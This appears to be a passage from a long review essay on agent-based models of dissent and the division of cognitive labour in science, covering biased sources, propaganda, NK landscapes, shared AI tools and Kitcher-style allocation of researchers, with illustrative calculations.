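This equals the better drug's 0.51 when h is 2. In a fully connected group of six, about two doctors must then be giving patients the worse drug at any time to counter the company's claims, which leaves 67 per cent of prescriptions for the better one. Holman and Bruner's simulations gave 63 per cent. The figure was 42 per cent on a wheel network, because fewer doctors see each honest trial and so more of them have to give the worse drug to counter the claims. Sparse networks protect a community against bad luck but make it more vulnerable to a biased source.

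Their remedy is to let doctors choose whom to trust. Each doctor compares every report with her own beliefs using a standard statistical test, and gives its source more weight if the report passes and less if it fails. When the company inflated its success rate by 8 percentage points, doctors in a fixed network almost never came to prescribe the better drug, but those who could adjust their trust prescribed it 80 per cent of the time. Large biases were easier to detect than small ones. A doctor who knows that the company's drug works for half of patients would expect a report inflated by 8 points to fail the test once it covers about 150 patients, whereas a report inflated by 3 points would need to cover about 1,070.

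Holman and Bruner compare their model with the history of DES, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. By 1954, four trials with more than 2,000 women had failed to show that it worked. Companies kept promoting it, and doctors still wrote roughly 100,000 prescriptions a year in the 1960s.

The company in the model is both immovable and biased, but only the bias prevents agreement. If it reported its 50 per cent honestly, the doctors would learn that its drug was slightly worse and stay with the better one, however long the company persisted. An immovable researcher with honest data doesn't mislead anyone and, like the stubborn supporters of B discussed earlier, may prevent lock-in.

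The trust test can also penalise a dissenter for being right. Suppose a community is confident that B succeeds 45 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 55. If a dissenter honestly reports 400 trials of B, her result will typically fall four standard errors from what her colleagues expect, so they will trust her less. O'Connor and Weatherall propose that scientists instead distrust sources whose results persistently differ from most other sources' results. That avoids penalising disagreement as such, but it requires other people to test the same option. When a dissenter is the only one testing it, her colleagues cannot tell an honest discovery from an inflated one until somebody repeats her trials.

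Blocking publication is a poor defence against a single biased agent. In Coates's simulations, a biased agent could win over enough reviewers for the journal to block honest evidence instead. With random publication, scientists used the better option most of the time in more runs, although they never settled on it completely. Blocking did better only when there were at least three biased agents alongside the ten honest scientists, or four if the honest ones explored, and both policies did badly at that point.

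### True results that mislead

A campaign can mislead people without reporting any false results. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models the tobacco industry's strategy with a propagandist who reads every scientist's results and sends policy makers only those that favour view A, when the correct view is B. The policy makers start out doubting B, run no trials and also hear directly from some of the scientists. In many simulations the scientists agreed on B while the policy makers became nearly certain of A.

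Suppose 20 scientists test B ten times each per round, and its success rate is 0.55. A batch of ten tests has, on average, one more success than failures. But 26 per cent of batches have more failures than successes, and the propagandist forwards all of these to the policy maker. Together they contain about 16 more failures than successes per round, so a policy maker who hears directly from fewer than 16 of the 20 scientists moves away from the truth on average. If each scientist ran 100 tests per round, misleading batches would be so much rarer that hearing from two scientists would be enough.

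This calculation lets policy makers count a result twice if they hear it from both the scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues prevented this double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern was similar. Adding scientists often made matters worse if each policy maker still listened to the same number of them, because the propagandist had more results that were misleading by chance to choose from. A propagandist who ran his own trials and hid the unwelcome results did best by dividing the trials into the smallest possible studies. Even a well-meaning journalist who reported one result for each side every round slowed the policy makers' acceptance of B.

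Slow agreement among scientists can also harm the public. When the propagandist is winning, each further round of debate gives him more results to forward to policy makers, so a sparse network that makes scientists more reliable may leave policy makers worse informed. Silencing the scientists whose results favoured A would still be the wrong response, because their data are honest and an unbiased picture has to include them. The propagandist causes the distortion by selecting which results to forward, and policy makers can correct it by reading the full set.

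### Whether anyone can pick out harmful dissent

Modellers decide in advance which agent is biased, but a real community has to work it out. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, argue that some dissent impedes science. They consider dissent harmful when four conditions all hold: wrongly rejecting the accepted view would have severe consequences; the dissenting research breaks established standards; it guards against risks to producers, such as needless regulation, while accepting greater risks to the public; and the two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

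The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reply that no such criterion works. According to Coates, they hold that a satisfactory criterion would have to identify inappropriate dissent without excluding legitimate dissent, and that existing proposals fail. The condition about standards is especially weak in a field without a paradigm, where the two sides may disagree about the standards themselves.

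*On epistemically detrimental dissent* criticises the proposal on different grounds, arguing that outside agendas and severe consequences are neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to be harmful. It holds that the harm depends on whether dissenters produce skewed science and spread it effectively to the public. The models support this emphasis. An inflated success rate does the same damage whether the person reporting it is greedy or sincere, and other researchers can check the rate by running their own trials, while motives are much harder to check.

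Coates's results suggest that a community may not need a criterion if it waits until the evidence is strong, because blocking all dissent at that point reduces accuracy only slightly. However, the scientists in the model agree on what counts as a success, and they can still be wrong about whether they have waited long enough. Tolerating a useless dissenter takes up time and attention, which can matter a great deal when a decision is urgent, as in an epidemic, but excluding the last honest researcher testing the better option can make an error permanent.

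The table sets out when each outcome is more likely.

| Condition | Exclusion is more likely to speed agreement on the truth | Exclusion is more likely to lock in error |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty of the dissenter's data | She inflates or selects her results | She reports all her results as they are |
| Response to evidence | Nothing moves her, and her reports are misleading | Evidence can move her, or she is immovable but honest |
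| Others testing the same option | Several others test it and share what they find | She is the only one testing it |
| Evidence already collected | Plenty, on both options | A few early results |
| Reason for excluding her | Her results keep differing from other people's trials of the same option | She disagrees with the majority |
| Number of biased sources | Several in a small community | One or none |

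## Problems with many interacting choices and no agreed measure of success

The models discussed so far mostly give researchers two options and one agreed way of counting successes, whereas a pre-paradigmatic field has many possible approaches and no agreed measure of success. An approach to alignment combines choices about what to study, which tools to use and which assumptions to make, and someone has to put that combination together before anyone can test it. As *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) points out, creating new theories draws on the same labour as developing existing ones, so a community that puts everyone to work on known theories will never have a new one to consider.

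Researchers in such a field may also disagree about which approaches have succeeded. Philip Kitcher's *Division of Cognitive Labor* considers the worry that there is no objective measure of how well evidence supports a theory, because equally reasonable people may care about different problems or use different criteria for solving them. De Langhe and Greiff extended models like Kitcher's from one standard to any number and found that the usual conclusions about how scientists divide their work no longer held. According to De Langhe, a community in traditional models moves towards a single, optimal consensus, but communities with several competing standards behave in more complicated ways.

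A dissenter may therefore accept the majority's measure of success but work on an approach that currently scores badly on it, or may think the majority is measuring the wrong thing.

### How a good combination can look bad

NK landscapes, which come from theoretical biology, represent a problem as a set of interacting choices. N is the number of choices, each with two settings. K is the number of other choices that affect how much each choice contributes to the total score.

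Suppose a team studies how neural networks work. It has to choose between small and large networks, between analysis by hand and automated tools, and between complete and partial explanations. N is therefore 3. If the value of each choice depends on both of the others, K is 2. The team currently studies small networks by hand and aims for complete explanations. Let its score depend on how many of these choices it changes:

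| Choices changed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| Any one | 0.4 |
| Any two | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.9 |

Each change makes things worse on its own, so a team that accepts only improvements will stay at 0.6 and never find the combination worth 0.9. This could not happen if K were 0, because each change would then have the same effect whatever the team did about the others. If all three together added 0.3, at least one of them would have to help by itself.

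Now suppose a dissenting team has already changed two of the choices and scores 0.5. Its score is lower than the first team's, but it is one step from the best combination. If it copies the first team, both will be stuck at 0.6. Even though every score is exact, the community loses the best approach because nobody has finished assembling it.

Lazer and Friedman's 2007 simulation used such landscapes. Each agent copied the best solution among its contacts. If its own solution was already the best, it changed a choice at random and kept the change only if it raised the score. On complex problems, well-connected communities were ahead at first, but networks that spread solutions more slowly did better in the end.

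When the teams copy each other matters for the same reason. Each time the dissenting team tries a random change, it has a one-in-three chance of picking the right one. If the two teams compare scores every second round, the dissenters get one try before they copy the first team, and the best combination survives in 33 per cent of cases. If they compare every fifth round, the dissenters get four tries, and it survives in 80 per cent of cases.

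### Copying something better instead of the best

A community can also protect unfinished approaches without limiting contact, by changing how its members copy one another. *Better than Best* (Wu 2023) compares Lazer and Friedman's agents, who copy their best-performing contact, with agents who copy a randomly chosen contact doing better than themselves. Suppose 100 agents with different scores can all see each other's solutions. If everyone copies the best solution, one round of copying eliminates the other 99. If everyone copies a better one at random, about 50 of the original solutions survive the round on average. A solution's chance of surviving falls steadily with its rank, from certainty for the best to zero for the worst.

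Wu simulated communities of 100 agents with N set at 20, which allows more than a million possible solutions, and ran 1,000 simulations for each set of parameters. In over 74 per cent of the parameter sets, communities whose agents copied a randomly chosen better solution finished with a higher average score than communities whose agents copied the best one. They did so in every set when agents did not copy every round. Communities that copied the best solution were ahead early on and usually agreed sooner, but their final scores fell considerably as the network became denser. Choosing at random among better solutions kept scores high even in dense networks.

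The exceptions occurred when agents copied every round. Agents with a middling solution may then find a fairly good improvement, and everyone copies it before others have finished exploring a more promising area. As in the three-choice example, variety helps only if people have time to develop what they are working on.

Wu also tested a mixed community in which 40 per cent of agents copied at random. It did better than a community where everyone copied the best, but worse than one where everyone copied at random. The agents who copied the best scored higher early on and shared in the later gains, so they were free-riding on the others. Even so, copying at random requires a smaller sacrifice than exploring does in a bandit model, because an agent never adopts a solution worse than its current one and gives up only the chance of a larger immediate improvement.

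In these models, the agents need to pursue rival answers, but they can judge them by the same standard because they all agree on the score and the score is correct. The dissenting team at 0.5 can admit that it is behind, as long as it has time to try another change. In practice, a team may be more willing to continue if it uses a different standard and doesn't think it is behind.

### Sharing predictions and sharing verdicts

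An NK landscape contains no theories, so its agents cannot disagree about why an approach works. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) models researchers who keep two theories in mind and judge each by how well it predicts new observations. Its example is a simplified version of the eighteenth-century dispute about combustion. The phlogiston theory predicts that a solid loses mass when it burns because it releases a substance, while the oxygen theory predicts that it gains mass because it takes something in.

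Each researcher has a set of predictions under each theory and a degree of support for each theory. Support changes with every observation:

new log odds on oxygen = old log odds + log (probability oxygen gave the observation / probability phlogiston gave it)

Researchers can share their predictions, their support, or both. In one experiment, the oxygen theory was right. Eight researchers observed only how much gas the burning material took up, and eight observed only the change in mass. The groups told each other what they would predict under each theory. The mass observers came to favour oxygen and the gas observers phlogiston, and they stayed opposed even as they kept communicating. When they also shared their support, both groups favoured oxygen.

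The theories initially predict the same average gas uptake, so the gas observers had little evidence to separate them. They probably came to prefer phlogiston because the theories differ slightly in how precisely they predict uptake, and these small differences add up over many rounds. The gas observers knew what the mass observers would predict under each theory, but could not infer from this which theory the mass observers' data favoured.

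Sharing support had this effect even though the sharing was weak. Each round, a researcher moved only 2 per cent of the way towards a weighted average of everyone's log odds, in which the other group counted for 5 per cent. This averaging moves the groups closer but doesn't change the sum of their log odds, which only new observations can change. In the long run, both groups therefore follow the group with the stronger evidence per round. Here that group was the mass observers, but a group with strong and misleading evidence would persuade the other in the same way.

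In another simulation, 24 researchers saw mass fall for 80 rounds and then rise. After the change, only four still observed everything clearly, while the other 20 gave gas and mass observations a hundredth of the normal weight. These 20 became nearly certain of oxygen within the 600 rounds only when the researchers shared support. Sharing predictions alone slightly improved their predictions but made them switch even more slowly than no communication did.

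Sharing verdicts can make researchers' beliefs less accurate. *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad, 2025) simulated groups of ten researchers who each collected one piece of evidence a round for 100 rounds. Unbiased researchers formed the most accurate beliefs when they shared the evidence itself. When they instead reported only whether they believed the hypothesis, they were generally less accurate than researchers who did not communicate. Listeners treated each report as new evidence, so they counted unchanged opinions again every round. Researchers in Hallgren and colleagues' model avoid this because they share degrees of support and average them.

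The gas and mass observers have something like rival standards, because each group judges theories by a different kind of fact. Kuhn's schools of electricity also disagreed about which effects were fundamental. But Hallgren and colleagues gave both simulated groups the same scoring rule and did not model incompatible vocabularies, so the groups understand each other's theories. Both theories also remain available throughout the simulation, and nobody chooses which experiments to run. The model therefore shows how rival standards can maintain a disagreement, but not whether a community benefits from keeping a theory most people have rejected.

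### Criticism between rival theories

Researchers also give each other reasons to think a theory is wrong. *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) represents each theory as a branching tree of arguments that researchers discover as they work. Each argument stands for a hypothesis that takes 30 days to investigate fully. Investigation may reveal that an argument from a rival theory attacks it. An attacked argument counts as defended if its own theory contains another argument that attacks the attacker. Researchers who discover an attack look for a defence, and every few rounds they consider moving to whichever theory has the most defended arguments.

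Criticism therefore creates work in this model, whereas in the Bala-Goyal model a bad result only lowers a researcher's credence. Borg and colleagues simulated 10 to 100 researchers in small teams and varied how often they shared findings outside the team. Teams that never shared performed worst. More sharing either helped or did no harm, even though researchers had to stop their own work to read what others sent. These results go against Zollman's finding that sparse networks are more reliable.

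When some simulated researchers hid the attacks they had found on their own theory, communities were less successful if each team worked on a single theory. Hiding attacks made little difference if teams mixed supporters of different theories. The mixed teams probably did better because members shared everything within the team, and so learned of problems that a theory's supporters would not have reported to outsiders. In Gabriel and O'Connor's simulations, researchers who discounted unwelcome results could help the group by continuing to test an option. But researchers who withhold criticism also deny others the chance to answer it.

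Borg and colleagues counted a run as successful if no theory ended with more researchers than the best one. A run could therefore succeed even if a minority stayed with another theory permanently, which the usual measure of reliability would count as a failure.

*Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* (2019) used a later version of the model to compare several ways of judging theories. Suppose three researchers know the same three arguments for theory X, one of which is defended, and the same six for theory Y, three of which are defended. The researcher who counts defended arguments prefers Y, which has three to X's one. The researcher who counts undefended arguments prefers X, which has two to Y's three. The researcher who looks at the share of arguments that are undefended prefers Y, because half of its arguments are undefended, compared with two-thirds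 of X's.

Communities that counted defended arguments did worst in every network. Under this standard, a theory scores higher the more work people have already done on it, and researchers who used it switched theories less often and so learned less about the alternatives. Variety was clearly linked to success only in these communities. Waiting before switching also helped only these communities, and only when everyone was connected. With the other standards, a delay either made no difference or slowed the community down.

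In these simulations, everyone in a community used the same standard. A community that cannot tell in advance which standard works has a reason to keep more than one in use. Michelini and Javier (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?*, tested communities whose members used different standards. Under certain conditions, moderate variety led to more satisfying results than a single standard did. Communities also benefited substantially when scientists shared every approach they had explored, including those they thought worthless. An approach that fails by one researcher's standard may be what another is looking for, but the second researcher will never see it if the first reports only successes.

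### When apparent success misleads

A community may also agree on a standard that misleads everyone. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, simulated scientists who could tell how well a theory fitted the data they had, but not how well it described the world. Between 20 and 200 scientists conducted 2,500 experiments over 300 rounds. Their environments had three to eight variables and contained both regular patterns and noise. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network trained on the results.

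Louis and Dubova ran 2,301 simulations with random settings. Simulated scientists whose theories fitted poorly were more likely to copy parts of a colleague's theory, and a setting called success bias controlled how strongly they preferred colleagues whose theories seemed to fit well. Louis and Dubova then compared perceived success (fit to the collected data) with actual success on 1,000 points sampled from the simulated world.

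Theories looked better than they were even when nobody copied anyone, and the gap grew sharply with the number of variables (a rank correlation of 0.82). Success bias made the gap larger. Its effects on the theories themselves were uneven:

| Measure | Correlation with success bias |
|---|---|
| Average perceived success | +0.17 |
| Average actual success | −0.05 |
| Actual success of the worst quarter of theories | +0.36 |
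| Actual success of the best quarter of theories | −0.57 |

Copying successful colleagues removed the worst theories but also made the best ones worse. This may be a worthwhile trade-off if a community mainly needs to avoid bad failures, but not if progress depends on its best theory.

Louis and Dubova also tested whether scientists who were more influential in the network of copying had more accurate theories. The correlation between influence and accuracy weakened as theories became more complex, because a larger neural network can fit noise more easily. For the most complex theories, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so being widely copied was not a reliable sign of accuracy.

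In communities with strong success bias, better judgement, meaning that influence tracked accuracy more closely, improved theories on average and improved the worst ones most. But even when these communities judged well, their best theories had a median error of 87.5, compared with 67.7 in communities without success bias. They could recognise the best theory available, but gathering around it reduced their chance of finding a better one.

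A search program then looked for the social settings that made theories appear most successful. It chose strong success bias and the most complex theories. Compared with random settings, its final settings ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success and the 32nd for actual success. They also made influence about as unequal as citations are in five real fields. This match is weak evidence that real scientists behave this way, since citations are unequal for many other reasons, as Louis and Dubova acknowledge.

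Rival answers offer limited protection here, because a dissenter's theory may be more accurate and still fit the existing data less well than one that fits the noise. Her colleagues would then drop it by their shared standard. This suggests a community also needs people who judge theories differently, for instance by testing them where nobody has yet collected data. The simulations didn't test this directly, because all scientists in a run followed the same rules and each held only one theory.

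### Advice from the same AI tool

Scientists who consult the same AI tool may end up making the same choices without seeing each other's work. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, studied this with communities of 100 agents on an NK landscape of 20 choices. The tool could advise on ten of the choices, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, such as how to work with patients. An agent who asked for advice gave up a round of exploring alone.

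How well the advice worked depended on how far each half of the problem could be solved separately. Fazelpour and colleagues measured this as the share of dependencies that stay within one half, counting each choice's dependence on itself. With K at 9, each choice has ten dependencies, so a share of 0.7 means that on average three of them are in the other half. They compared three kinds of advice with having no tool:

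| Advice | What the tool recommends | Halves fully separate | Share of 0.7 or below | Effect on variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The best agent's settings for the ten choices | Helps, but less with heavy use | Little benefit, and harm with heavy use | Falls by 25% on average |
| Randomised | The settings of a random agent from the top tenth | Helps, even with heavier use | Little benefit, and harm with heavy use | Falls |
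| Personalised | The one change that most improves the agent's own approach | Helps, but slightly less than randomised | Helps substantially | Holds steady or rises slightly with light use |

The three-choice example shows why uniform advice can fail. Suppose one team has found the combination worth 0.9, and a tool that covers only two of the choices recommends that team's settings to everyone. The team at 0.6 would drop to 0.5 by changing only those two, so it refuses and has wasted a round. Picking a different leader at random doesn't solve this problem, because the tool still covers only two choices. Personalised advice wouldn't help this team either, since no single change improves its result.

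Uniform advice can also bring gains so quickly that the whole community settles on a solution that is good but not the best. Communities whose members could each explore only five of the 20 choices kept a small benefit at the end. When members could explore 15, the early gains often turned into losses, because these communities would have found better solutions without the advice. The loss of variety was not harmful in itself, since communities whose halves were nearly separate lost more variety and still ended with better solutions.

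Personalised advice looks best partly because the simulated tool has complete information about each agent's approach and the exact effect of any change. Adding errors to the recommendations made personalised advice slightly worse but didn't alter the pattern. But the agents can immediately check every recommendation and reject the bad ones, which real researchers often cannot do. The model also leaves out the risk that personalised advice reinforces what a person already believes.

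All agents see the true score, so the tool can reduce only the variety of answers. Fazelpour and colleagues build on Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's account of scientific "monocultures". Messeri and Crockett are also concerned about the choices built into a tool, such as how it defines a question or ranks results. Researchers may adopt these choices without noticing and believe they are exploring widely. A community could then lose its rival standards while still appearing to have many different answers.

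Evidence from real science is consistent with some narrowing. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao et al., 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 per cent reduction in the range of topics studied and a 22 per cent reduction in scientists' engagement with one another. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to a shift towards areas with the most data.

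Scientists who adopt AI may differ from others in ways that affect their careers, so the tools may not account for all of their individual advantage. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) describes the evidence on scientific creativity as mixed, because AI can both expand what individuals can do and concentrate their attention. The topic figure also does not measure whether scientists now judge results more alike. In Zollman's simulations, weaker contact between researchers preserves variety, but in Hao and colleagues' data, contact and variety fell together. One possible reason is that people who rely on the same tools and datasets can converge without learning from each other. If so, reducing communication would not protect dissent.

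## Calculating how many dissenters and for how long

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines an episode in the history of chemistry. Just before noon on 23 April 1787, the evidence favours the phlogiston theory over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the figures, and all rational chemists switch theories as soon as they hear the result. Kitcher calls this a badly run community because, with the evidence so evenly balanced, it should have had people working on both theories.

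He then asks how someone with complete control of the scientific workforce would divide it, and his answer gives a formula for the size of a minority. How long the minority should continue depends on how fast it can collect evidence, and has to be calculated separately. Nobody has measured the numbers that either calculation needs for alignment research, so the results below are illustrations based on stated assumptions. They are more useful for showing what the answers depend on than as estimates.

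### Dividing people between two approaches

Kitcher's main example is a group of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives a single chemist a better chance of success, so everyone uses it, and if only model-building can work, they never find the structure. Kitcher describes each method by a return function, which gives the probability that the method delivers an answer when n people use it. He assumes that at most one method will succeed and that people can recognise a correct answer.

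Suppose exactly one of two approaches is viable, the favoured one with probability 0.8 and its rival with probability 0.2. If an approach is viable, n people working on it solve the problem within a set period with probability 1 − exp(−cn), where c measures how much each person contributes. At c = 0.1, one person has a 9.5 per cent chance and ten people have a 63 per cent chance. If m of the community's N members work on the rival approach,

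chance of success = 0.8 × (1 − exp(−c(N − m))) + 0.2 × (1 − exp(−cm))

This is highest when moving one more person across would gain as much as it loses, which happens at

m = (N − ln(0.8/0.2)/c) / 2

or at zero if that is negative. When c is 0.1, ln(0.8/0.2)/c is about 14. The first 14 people should therefore all join the favoured approach. By then, crowding has cut the value of another person there to a quarter of what it was, the same as the value of the first person on the rival approach. Beyond 14, the community should divide additional people equally.

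| People | c | Best minority | Chance of success with no minority | Chance of success with the best minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 51% | 51% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 3 | 69% | 71% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 43 | 80% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 76% | 82% |

Having a large minority matters much more than its exact size. In the community of 100, a minority of 10 raises the chance of success from 80 to 93 per cent, and a minority of 20 raises it to 97 per cent.

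Suppose the community of 20 uses its best split and nobody solves the problem. Seventeen people have failed with the favoured approach and only three with its rival, so the favoured approach loses more credibility. Bayes' rule multiplies 0.8 by exp(−1.7) and 0.2 by exp(−0.3), which gives 0.146 and 0.148. The two approaches are almost equally probable, so the next split should be ten and ten. The same thing happens whenever the best split puts anyone on the rival approach, because an extra person would then be worth the same on either side, which requires the two approaches to be equally probable after a failure.

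The ten people with c at 0.1 all start on the favoured approach, but a fruitless period lowers its probability from 0.8 to 0.6. Three of them should then switch, and after a second fruitless period the split should be five and five. They have reason to take up an approach that nobody has worked on because exactly one of the two is viable, so failure with one is evidence for the other. In the Bala-Goyal model, a community that has dropped B has no such reason to return to it.

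### How the split depends on the assumptions

The best minority changes considerably with the starting probabilities, especially in small groups.

| Assumption | 10 people, c = 0.1 | 20 people, c = 0.1 | 100 people, c = 0.1 | 10 people, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one viable, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 43 | 3 |
| Exactly one viable, 0.6 and 0.4 | 3 | 8 | 48 | 4 |
| Exactly one viable, 0.95 and 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
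| Each viable independently, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| As in the first row, but with an even chance that a shared mistake dooms the minority | 0 | 0 | 40 | 2 |

In the fourth row, both approaches may work, so some of the minority's successes only duplicate the majority's. In the last row, the dissenters may all rely on the same wrong assumption, which halves the chance that they can succeed from 0.2 to 0.1, however many of them there are. The possibility that neither approach works does not change the first split, provided the favoured approach is still four times as likely to work as its rival.

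Kitcher also considers approaches that need a critical mass. Progress is slow at first, speeds up as people join, and levels off at some number M, beyond which more people add nothing. With n people, the approach reaches this fraction of its full potential:

3(n/M)² − 2(n/M)³

If M is 10, one person achieves 3 per cent of what is possible, three people achieve 22 per cent and five achieve 50 per cent. With probabilities of 0.8 for the favoured approach and 0.2 for the other, a community of ten should put everyone on the favoured approach, a community of 15 should divide nine to six, and a community of 20 should divide equally. A lone dissenter is therefore close to useless when work needs a team, and a community that wants a dissenting minority needs one large enough to make progress.

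These calculations count only the chance of solving the problem. For rival theories, Kitcher also counts the harm when everyone works on the wrong one. He gives a value of u₁ to everyone having worked on the true theory, −u₁ to everyone having worked on the false one, a smaller positive value u₂ to a divided community that settles the question, and zero to one that doesn't. If p is the chance that the true theory overcomes its current problems once enough people work on it, dividing is better when

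p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the two theories. With 0.8 and 0.2, and u₂ at nine-tenths of u₁, p must be above 0.67. With 0.55 and 0.45, it needs to be above only 0.11. Urgency raises u₁ relative to u₂, which makes division harder to justify.

### What researchers choose when they compete for credit

Nobody has the complete control Kitcher imagines, so he asks whether ambition could produce a good split without it. Suppose everyone on the successful approach has an equal chance of winning a prize. A researcher will then join a less promising approach if it is uncrowded enough. Kitcher shows that when c is large, researchers end up divided roughly in proportion to the approaches' prospects, here 80 to 20.

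With c at 0.1, a community of 100 settles with 83 people on the favoured approach and 17 on the rival. The best minority would be 43, but 17 still gives a 96 per cent chance of success. In a community of 20, nobody joins the rival approach, because each person on the favoured approach has a 3.5 per cent chance of the prize and the first to leave would have only 1.9 per cent. Leaving first becomes worthwhile only when the community has 42 members, although a minority improves the chance of success in much smaller communities. The ten people with c at 0.3 also all stay on the favoured approach, even though a minority of three would raise the chance of success by six percentage points.

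Ambition can fail to produce dissenters in large communities too, if the rival approach needs a critical mass. Among 100 people with M at 10, everyone starts with a 0.8 per cent chance of the prize. One person switching to the rival approach alone would have a 0.56 per cent chance, but two switching together would have 1.04 per cent each. Kitcher concludes that some local autocracy can help, because a laboratory director who changes approach takes the whole laboratory along.

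The philosopher Michael Strevens developed the argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and those close behind get almost none. Strevens argues that this rule allocates researchers efficiently when a second success adds little to the first. If society needs only one solution, it gains little from paying many people to try the same approach, and the rule makes an approach less attractive as more people take it up.

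*Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that this defence relies on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. If first announcements are often wrong, a second success is valuable because it shows that the first was real. Strevens's own *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) considers several reasons why the rule may fail and leave one research programme with far more people than is optimal.

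Researchers also need to know what everyone else is working on. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists who chose between two equally valuable projects, one of which was harder and needed more people. Each scientist was rewarded for how much they added to a project's chance of success, and could see only the choices of colleagues within a certain distance. When scientists could see everyone's choices, they divided themselves well between the projects. When they could see about a third of the others, most joined the easier project, and when they could see fewer than about an eighth, nobody worked on the harder one. This happened because the easier project always appears to need more people to someone who sees only a few colleagues. Muldoon and Weisberg accept that researchers in very small fields may know almost everything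 their colleagues are working on, which gives small fields an advantage here.

Credit may also fail to reach the person who earned it. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider argue that each researcher credits whoever they first hear made a discovery, so the better-connected of two discoverers can get the prestige. In 1935, Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics, but few people noticed. John Bell found it independently in 1964 and got the credit. A dissenter on the edge of a field who expects the same treatment has less reason to take the risk. Rubin and Schneider conclude that uneven networks can move the division of labour away from the optimum.

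### How long a test takes

Suppose the prevailing approach succeeds half the time, and dissenters think theirs succeeds 55 per cent of the time. The community will accept this if the dissenters' results would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of arising from a rate of 50 per cent. If the dissenters are right, they want an 80 per cent chance of passing the test. The standard formula gives

trials = ((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 616

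where 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent. The dissenters pass with 329 successes or more. If each of them can run 20 informative trials a year, they need about 31 person-years of work. Three dissenters would take about ten years and ten would take about three. Changing the dissenters' true success rate has a much larger effect:

| Dissenters' true success rate | Trials | 3 dissenters | 10 dissenters |
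|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 152 | 2.5 years | 9 months |
| 0.55 | 616 | 10 years | 3 years |
| 0.51 | 15,455 | 258 years | 77 years |

No minority of plausible size can detect the one-point advantage in the last row at this pace. It may not need to, since the community loses only one success per hundred attempts by missing it.

The test is also more likely to reject a better approach (one time in five) than to accept a useless one (one time in 20), and a wrong rejection becomes permanent if the community ends the work after a failed test. Reducing the rate of wrong rejections to one in 20 as well takes about 1,077 trials, or 18 years for three dissenters.

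All these figures assume that the trials have independent errors. Suppose instead that each year's experimental setup shifts the measured success rate up or down by about five percentage points, as much as the difference the dissenters hope to find. Dissenters who each build their own setup can average these shifts out, and take 12 years if there are three of them or just under four if there are ten. If they all share one setup each year, the number of years becomes

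616 × (1 + 0.01 × (t − 1)) / t

where t is the total number of trials they run in a year. Three dissenters then need 16 years and ten need nine. Even with unlimited people, the answer cannot fall below about six years, because each year provides only one independent setup. If the same flaw persists from year to year, more trials will never remove it. Ten dissenters who share their methods may therefore add less than four who do not.

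### What a deadline changes

The test above can be unhelpful when a community must choose by a fixed deadline. After five years, three dissenters have run 300 trials and have only slightly better than an even chance of passing, although ten dissenters would have about a 93 per cent chance. But the community does not need the 5 per cent standard, which protects the prevailing approach from a challenger. It could adopt whichever approach has the better record. If the dissenters' true rate is 0.55, the community would then choose the better approach about 96 per cent of the time after 300 trials, and about 78 per cent of the time after a single year's 60 trials. This rule would often lead the community to switch when the two approaches are equally good, but the only loss would be the trouble of switching.

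In the allocation formula, c is each person's contribution over the whole time available. If ten people each contribute 0.1 a year, c is 0.1 when one year remains and 0.3 when three years remain. All ten should work on the favoured approach if one year remains, but about three should work on its rival if three years remain.

The three-year group could also postpone its dissent. If all ten work on the favoured approach for nearly 17 months and then split equally between the two, they put about eight person-years into the rival approach, the same as with a standing minority of about three. Their chance of success by the deadline is also the same, 82 per cent, and on average they succeed sooner because they begin with the more probable approach. This plan assumes that five people can change fields immediately. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, notes that moving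 scientists from one method to another is difficult in practice and that planning their training is important. If each of the five spends six months learning the rival approach, the group loses 2.5 of its eight person-years. A standing minority that already knows the approach avoids this loss, which is a reason to keep dissenters at work throughout, even when postponing dissent would be the best plan if retraining took no time.

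### Why small groups face the harder choice

In Zollman's model, small groups are the most likely to abandon a good option by accident, though the risk is serious only within a narrow range of conditions. But small groups also lose the most when they assign people to a rival approach as a safeguard. With c at 0.1 and the original probabilities, assigning three people to the rival approach lowers the chance of success from 51 to 45 per cent in a group of ten, but raises it from 80 to 85 per cent in a group of 100.

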